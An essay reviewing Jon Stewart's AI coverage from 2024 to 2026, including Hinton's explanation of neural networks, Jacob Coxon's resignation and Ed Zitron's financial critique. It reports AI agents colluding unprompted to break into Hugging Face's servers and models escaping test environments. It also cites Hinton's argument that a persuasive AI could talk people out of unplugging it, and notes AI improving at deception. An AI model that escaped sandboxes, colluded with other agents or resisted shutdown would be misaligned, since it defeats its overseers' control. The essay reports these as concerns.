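His criticism of the executives doesn't depend on the history. Promising that AI could cure cancer doesn't address the worry about jobs, because AI could do that and also put accountants out of work, and someone would still have to decide how those accountants would pay their rent.

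His guest, Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission, came to discuss the power of large technology companies, which is a different problem from AI replacing workers. Competition law might stop one company from keeping all the profits of AI, but competing AI companies would replace workers just as readily, and perhaps sooner.

### Trump's interest in AI, 21 September 2026

By September 2026 people inside the AI industry were giving much darker warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said that colleagues in the field accepted a real chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade. Trump was unmoved. In *Jon Stewart Pauses After He Mocks Trump's Relationship With His Kids*, Foutch (2026) described Trump's recent position as "aggressively pro-AI". Stewart cited Coxon's warning and asked why Trump wanted no safeguards.

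The best part of the monologue compared AI with immigration. Stewart played clips of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Fox News presenters making light of complaints that data centres were using up resources, AI would take jobs and AI systems had broken into other computers. "What if I told you the AI name wasn't Claude but Pedro?" he asked. (Claude is Anthropic's AI model.) According to The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart has a terrifying theory about Trump's AI obsession*, he then showed the same people warning that immigrants were taking Americans' jobs and resources.

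This is the programme's old method of showing a speaker contradicting himself, and it works well here. Anyone who minds losing a job to an immigrant needs a reason not to mind losing it to software. The comparison is also awkward for Stewart's own side, because people who dismiss the first fear have to explain why they take the second seriously. One decent reply is that immigrants create work for other people by spending their wages, which AI systems don't do.

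Stewart was less convincing on Trump's motives. He pointed to the president's investments in AI companies, which are a reason for suspicion but don't prove that they changed any policy. Trump might have favoured the industry anyway to promote economic growth or compete with China. A White House spokesperson told the BBC that there was "no conflict of interest", because neither Trump nor his family could influence how the portfolio was invested. That addresses whether Trump picks the shares, but not whether a president who knows what he owns could raise its value.

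Stewart then dropped the question for a joke about Trump: "He's not supporting AI. He's AI!" He had earlier shown Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", malfunctioning in an interview, and he set up the joke with clips of Trump slurring his words and demanding a lot of water.

### Companies that regulate themselves, 5 October 2026

Eight days later, on 29 September, Trump had lunch at the White House with Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and announced that industry leaders had signed a voluntary accord on AI. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord would include internal and external reviews of the technology, though details were not yet available. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and promised not to limit AI's growth. The Daily Show made fun of the "morally binding" agreement the next night, according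 to *'The Daily Show' Takes Down Trump's 'Morally Binding' Agreement With AI CEOs* (Welch, 2026).

Stewart took up AI on 5 October. He intercut clips of executives predicting the end of poverty and disease with clips of similar executives stammering when asked about jobs or human survival. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction* quotes him asking why the country couldn't "just fucking slow this down" instead of leaving regulation to people with a clear conflict of interest. Trump had said that these "seriously high-IQ people" were watching over each other, and Stewart replied that such people had also watched over each other before the 2008 financial crisis.

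The comparison is a good one. Before the crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the largest American investment banks under a voluntary scheme. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the scheme in September 2008, saying the crisis had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work". AI companies have the same problem. A company bears the cost of delaying its own product, while the harm from an unsafe product falls mostly on other people.

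Stewart left out some facts that make the accord look a little better. External reviews are more than pure self-regulation if the reviewers are independent and can publish what they find. *Trump Swats Down AI Regulation, Urges 'Tremendous Self-Policing' Among 'Super Intelligence' Companies* (James, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-member board to oversee the industry. Neither the reviews nor the board would be much use against a company that ignored their advice, unless somebody had the power to stop it.

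He also offered a simpler explanation for Trump's position. "What, did they give you millions of dollars or something?" he asked, and then told the audience that they had. *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump’s Potentially World-Ending Grift* (Boyle, 2026) put Musk's donations to the 2024 campaign at $290 million. But Musk, Trump's largest donor, fits this explanation poorly. That September he had publicly called for time to let safety measures catch up, as had Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and this was more caution than Trump wanted. The accord much better suited Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had played down the danger.

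The executives' calls for a slowdown help Stewart's case for regulation, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and a law that binds all of them removes that disadvantage.

The usual objection is that no American law binds China. Stewart played a clip of Senator Ted Cruz saying of killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", and offered a third option: "No killer robots. Maybe?" That is a funny answer to Cruz, who talked as if the robots were inevitable, but it ignores that the United States would need an agreement with China and a way to check that both sides kept it. Stewart could have quoted Trump's boast, on the day of the accord, that America was "leading by a lot", since a country with a large lead can lose some of it and still be ahead.

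The monologue ended with a sketch about Jolly, the cuddly animated mascot of Meta's AI agent. Jolly wanted power of attorney over Stewart's life and, after failing to charm him, threatened to get into the water systems and launch missiles.

Stewart then interviewed Coxon, who said he had seen the danger when AI agents from OpenAI worked together, without being told to, to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Stewart told him that the conversation was "more sobering than I imagined it to be" and asked how many people in the industry had spoken out: "Ten of you? Fifteen?" *‘More Sobering Than I Imagined’* (Austin, 2026) reported that the two also debated the utopia that technology leaders promise. Two and a half years earlier, Stewart had treated that utopia mainly as a cover for job losses.

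His concern grew from jobs to human survival and the industry's hold over the government that was supposed to regulate it. He still worried about lost jobs, which came up in both autumn monologues, and Khan had already discussed the power of a few companies in 2024. Much of the change came from the news. In April 2024 he was mocking executives for promising too much, and by the autumn of 2026 some of the same executives were asking for a slowdown.

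Stewart returned to the subject on 30 November 2026, when he built a tower of props to mock the idea that the future of civilisation depended on Nvidia and a handful of billionaires (Gilmour, 2026, *‘Civilizational Jenga!’ Jon Stewart Loses It*). He asked the billionaires whether they expected everyone to "just accept this precarious civilizational Jenga" (The A.V. Club, *Jon Stewart attempts to get to the bottom of the NVIDIA scandal*).

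## The Weekly Show podcast and its interviews about AI, 2024 to 2026

Comedy Central announced The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart in May 2024, three months after he returned to the network on Monday nights, and released the first episode on 6 June. Paramount Audio and Stewart's company, Busboy Productions, make the podcast, which comes out weekly as audio and as video on YouTube. Stewart talks to a guest, or sometimes two, for an hour or more. Afterwards he chats with his producers, who read him questions from the audience. The podcast is a lot like the one he made at Apple, except that the Apple podcast accompanied a television show.

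In October 2025 Stewart interviewed two people worried about AI in the same week, one on The Daily Show and one on The Weekly Show. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, came on The Daily Show on the Monday, after a monologue about the government shutdown. According to the episode summary in TheTVDB's *Tristan Harris* (2025), they discussed job losses, companies that put being first to market ahead of safety, and the effect of AI on human growth. The summary also includes the claim that AI had cut entry-level work by 13 per cent. That figure probably comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford, who found a relative fall of 13 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is much narrower than a fall in all entry-level work.

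### "Our own destruction"

When the podcast began, Stewart's main worry about AI was jobs, as it had been in his April monologue. He put it most gloomily a few days after the first episode, in an interview on The Town where he also explained his break with Apple. "We are aiding and abetting in our own destruction," he said. *Jon Stewart rings the alarm on AI* (Berger, 2024) makes clear that he was talking about work, not human extinction. Companies train AI on what people have made so that it can do the same work more efficiently, and Stewart thought it made no sense for people to help.

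He also said companies probably had confidential versions "frighteningly capable of replacing 70% of the labor force", and that AI would do its damage "in a week" once it arrived. He gave no evidence for either claim, and more than two years later nothing on that scale has happened. Even when a technology is good enough, employers take time to reorganise around it. Stewart did say the upheaval was "not inevitable", and he asked the better question of how people could use AI as a tool "without it becoming the factory".

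MIT's *The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart* (2026) lists Stewart's April 2026 interview with the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor about AI and the future of work. Acemoglu had estimated in 2024 that companies could profitably automate only about 5 per cent of tasks within ten years. Autor had argued that AI could let people without elite training do some expert work, such as nurses taking on more of what doctors do. Acemoglu explained how he reached his figure, but it is probably too low given how much AI has improved since then.

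### Geoffrey Hinton, 9 October 2025

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the learning systems behind modern AI. He spent about half of his conversation with Stewart explaining how they work. The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript.

Hinton began with a single brain cell, which he said can only sometimes "go ping". Pings from other cells act as votes for or against it pinging, and the strength of each connection sets the number of votes. The brain learns mainly by changing those strengths. A concept such as "spoon" is a group of cells that ping together, and most of them also ping for "fork". Hinton compared these groups to political coalitions, and Stewart concluded, "Your brain operates on peer pressure."

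An artificial neural network imitates this on a computer. Hinton's example was a network that detects whether a picture contains a bird. The bottom layer records the brightness of every pixel, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels needs a million neurons. In the next layer, each neuron detects a small piece of edge. One might have positive connections to three pixels on the left and equally strong negative connections to three on the right. Suppose a bright pixel counts as 1, a dark one as 0, and every connection has a strength of 1. An evenly bright patch gives 3 − 3 = 0, and the neuron doesn't ping. A patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives 3 − 0 = 3, and the neuron pings. Higher layers combine edges into a possible beak or eye, then a beak and an eye into a possible head, and finally a head, a foot and a wing tip into a probable bird.

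Wiring all of this by hand would take far too long. It takes less work to start with small random connection strengths, so that the network rates every picture as 50 per cent likely to be a bird. Someone could then strengthen one connection slightly, keep the change if the answers improve on average over a batch of pictures, and move on to the next connection. This would still be too slow for a large network, which has a trillion connections that each need many changes.

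Backpropagation solves this problem. It compares the network's answer with the right one and sends the error backwards through the layers. It uses calculus to work out, for all the connections at once, whether to strengthen or weaken each one. After enough pictures, the network has edge and beak detectors that nobody designed. Hinton said that many people had invented the method and that his group had its "eureka" moment in 1986, followed by disappointment. They had too little data and computing power, by a factor of perhaps a million.

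Language models learn the same way from text. Given the start of a passage, the network estimates how likely each possible next word is. Backpropagation then adjusts the network to make the actual next word more likely. Afterwards, people rate the model's answers as good or bad, which Hinton compared to training a dog. He considered this stage fairly superficial because someone else can retrain the same model to behave differently.

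Stewart's questions were useful because he knew little about the subject. He objected that the brightness of pixels seemed a poor way to recognise a bird, and that feathers or a beak would be better, which is why the network needs layers. He also asked why identical copies of a network would learn different things. Hinton answered that each copy can read a different part of the internet, and the copies then average their changes so that all of them benefit. People can't share what they learn this way, and at the beginning of 2023 this difference had persuaded Hinton that digital networks were "a better form of computation than us".

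Stewart's guesses were less useful, and Hinton corrected two of them. Stewart assumed that programmers teach a network what foreground and background are, which is the older approach that neural networks replaced. He also thought companies build language models by changing one connection at a time, which is a hopeless method.

When Stewart called a model's prediction "merely a statistical exercise", Hinton asked him how he chose his own next word, and Stewart had no idea. Hinton said that people do it in "pretty much the same" way as language models. This was a good answer to anyone who thinks prediction can't involve understanding, but Hinton was more certain than the evidence allows. Neuroscientists still don't know what determines which connections change in the brain, and many doubt that it uses anything like backpropagation.

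### The dangers Hinton named

Hinton distinguished the risk of people misusing AI from the risk of AI itself taking over. He thought misuse was more urgent, and his main example was someone using detailed personal data to manipulate voters in the 2026 midterm elections. He agreed with Stewart that AI might help someone invent a nerve agent, and added that it might also help someone create a lethal, contagious and slow-acting virus. He also expected AI to replace "mundane intellectual labor". When Stewart brought up electricity use and a financial bubble, Hinton said both were real threats but would not destroy humanity.

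Stewart found an AI takeover harder to imagine. He assumed that an AI would first have to become sentient and then conceited, like a man on a bar stool who thinks everyone else is an idiot. Hinton asked Stewart why he connected turning on humans with sentience. That was the right question, but Hinton didn't pursue it and instead explained his theory of the mind, in which chatbots already have subjective experiences.

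Hinton imagined secretly putting a prism in front of a robot's camera, so that the robot points to the wrong place. When someone explains the trick, the robot says it had the subjective experience that the object was where it had pointed. Hinton considers this a subjective experience in the same sense as a person's. Most sceptics would accept that the example shows a machine could use the phrase correctly, but they doubt that the machine would feel anything when it did. Stewart barely questioned the argument, and the conversation never returned to why an AI without an ego might want power. Hinton has answered elsewhere that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more control, so a capable system has a reason to seek control whatever its goal.

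Stewart was better at practical objections. He asked why anyone should fear a machine that people can unplug, and Hinton replied that an AI much more persuasive than any human could talk the person in charge out of unplugging it. Stewart also doubted Hinton's prediction that countries would work together to stop AI from taking over, since each wants to use it to gain an advantage over the others. Hinton replied that countries would keep their methods for making AI smarter secret but share ways of making it not want to take over, because no government wants that to happen anywhere. The distinction is sensible but hard to maintain. Training models on human ratings, for example, grew partly out of safety research but also made chatbots good enough to sell, so a country that shares a safety method may also be improving its rival's products.

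In 2025, Hinton said most experts expected AI to be much smarter than people within 20 years. That December, he told CNN he was probably more worried than he had been two years earlier, because AI had improved faster than he expected, particularly at reasoning and deceiving people.

### Jacob Coxon, 5 October 2026

Stewart interviewed Jacob Coxon on The Daily Show, rather than on the podcast, on the night of his monologue about companies that regulate themselves. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives".

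*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that his argument was more careful than that. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He was afraid that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had been there for only four months, so his view of the company was a short one. On the other hand, he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss the warning as a way of promoting the company. (He still had shares in OpenAI.)

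Other sources support some of his evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face that he described to Stewart was one of several incidents. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to an Associated Press report carried in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The companies paused some of their tests to add safeguards. By 17 September, OpenAI had found six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). These incidents show that the companies don't fully control the systems they already have. Whether a later system could kill everyone depends on how much more capable it becomes and whether control improves as quickly.

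Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied on X, speaking for himself, that "Jacob is correct here." He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. His admission about the plan is more informative than the percentage, because developing a plan is his job, while the percentage is a personal judgement that nobody can check.

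Austin reported that Stewart told Coxon he was "dumbstruck". Stewart guessed that only ten or fifteen insiders had spoken out, which was probably too low. Mills mentions other researchers who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, and Hubinger had just publicly agreed with Coxon without quitting. People like Hubinger are harder to understand than those who quit. Fear of a less careful competitor is a good reason to stay only if their own company would behave better under pressure, and Coxon no longer believed it would.

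### Ed Zitron and the money, 28 October 2026

Three weeks later Stewart's podcast guest was Ed Zitron, a technology writer who argues that the returns from AI have not justified the spending on it. Stewart had already asked Hinton how OpenAI made money when, as he understood it, about 3 per cent of its users paid. Hinton said that it was mainly "speculation at present".

The usual objection to Zitron is that his forecasts have a poor record. His March 2024 newsletter essay "Have We Reached Peak AI?" argued that the boom was close to its limit. He deserves less trust when he calls the peak again, because ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users a few months before that essay to 800 million by October 2025.

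But a popular product can still lose money, especially if every answer costs something to produce. In November 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the revenue. Revenue would have to keep growing very fast to cover them, so Zitron's basic complaint was reasonable even though his timing was bad. MPR News reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. That will require them to publish audited accounts, from which investors should learn more than they can from Zitron's or Altman's forecasts.

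Zitron and Coxon could both be right. Investors lost fortunes on railways and early internet companies, but both technologies survived. An AI system that can break into another company's servers is dangerous whether or not it earns back its cost. A crash might slow the race that Coxon fears, but companies running out of money may be more tempted to skip safety tests.

### Gil Durán and Stewart's choice of guests

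On 18 November 2026 Stewart interviewed Gil Durán, a journalist who used to work for Democratic politicians, about his book *The Nerd Reich: Big Tech, Trump & Fascism*. In *'Capitalism Has Declared War On Democracy'*, Christy (2026) complained of a "flood of Nazi and fascist accusations" and wrote that the podcast had gone off the rails. Christy writes for NewsBusters, which is run by the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as falsehoods in the media.

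Christy quotes a question from Stewart that partly supports the criticism. Stewart more or less gave Durán the answer when he asked about technology leaders, "This a purposeful threat to democracy, yes?" But he went on to ask whether they had "made specific moves" against democracy, and a sceptical interviewer should ask for specifics. There is a good answer for some of them. The investor Peter Thiel, for example, wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. That is very little evidence about other technology leaders, many of whom may just want low taxes and weak regulation, like executives in most industries.

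The Hinton interview is a better test because it shows Stewart over a whole conversation. He told Hinton his theory that the heads of the big technology companies all want to be "the next emperor", except perhaps Thiel and Elon Musk, whom he considered more ideological. Hinton said there was sadly "quite a lot of truth" in this, and they moved on without either offering evidence. Stewart had questioned Hinton persistently about neurons and China, where Stewart was unsure of the answer, but he was much less curious about a claim he already believed. At Apple he had been far tougher on Larry Summers and Nathan Dahm, with whom he disagreed.

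His choice of guests makes this worse. Hinton, Harris and Coxon warned him about AI, Zitron attacked its finances, and Durán attacked the people who own it. Acemoglu and Autor are academics. Hinton was the most positive of the three who warned him, because he thought the benefits for health care and education were too great for anyone to stop development. None of these guests was there to defend a company that builds AI. An executive would probably have brought the kind of marketing Stewart complained about on Crossfire, but Stewart could still have asked why the company keeps making a product its own researchers fear.
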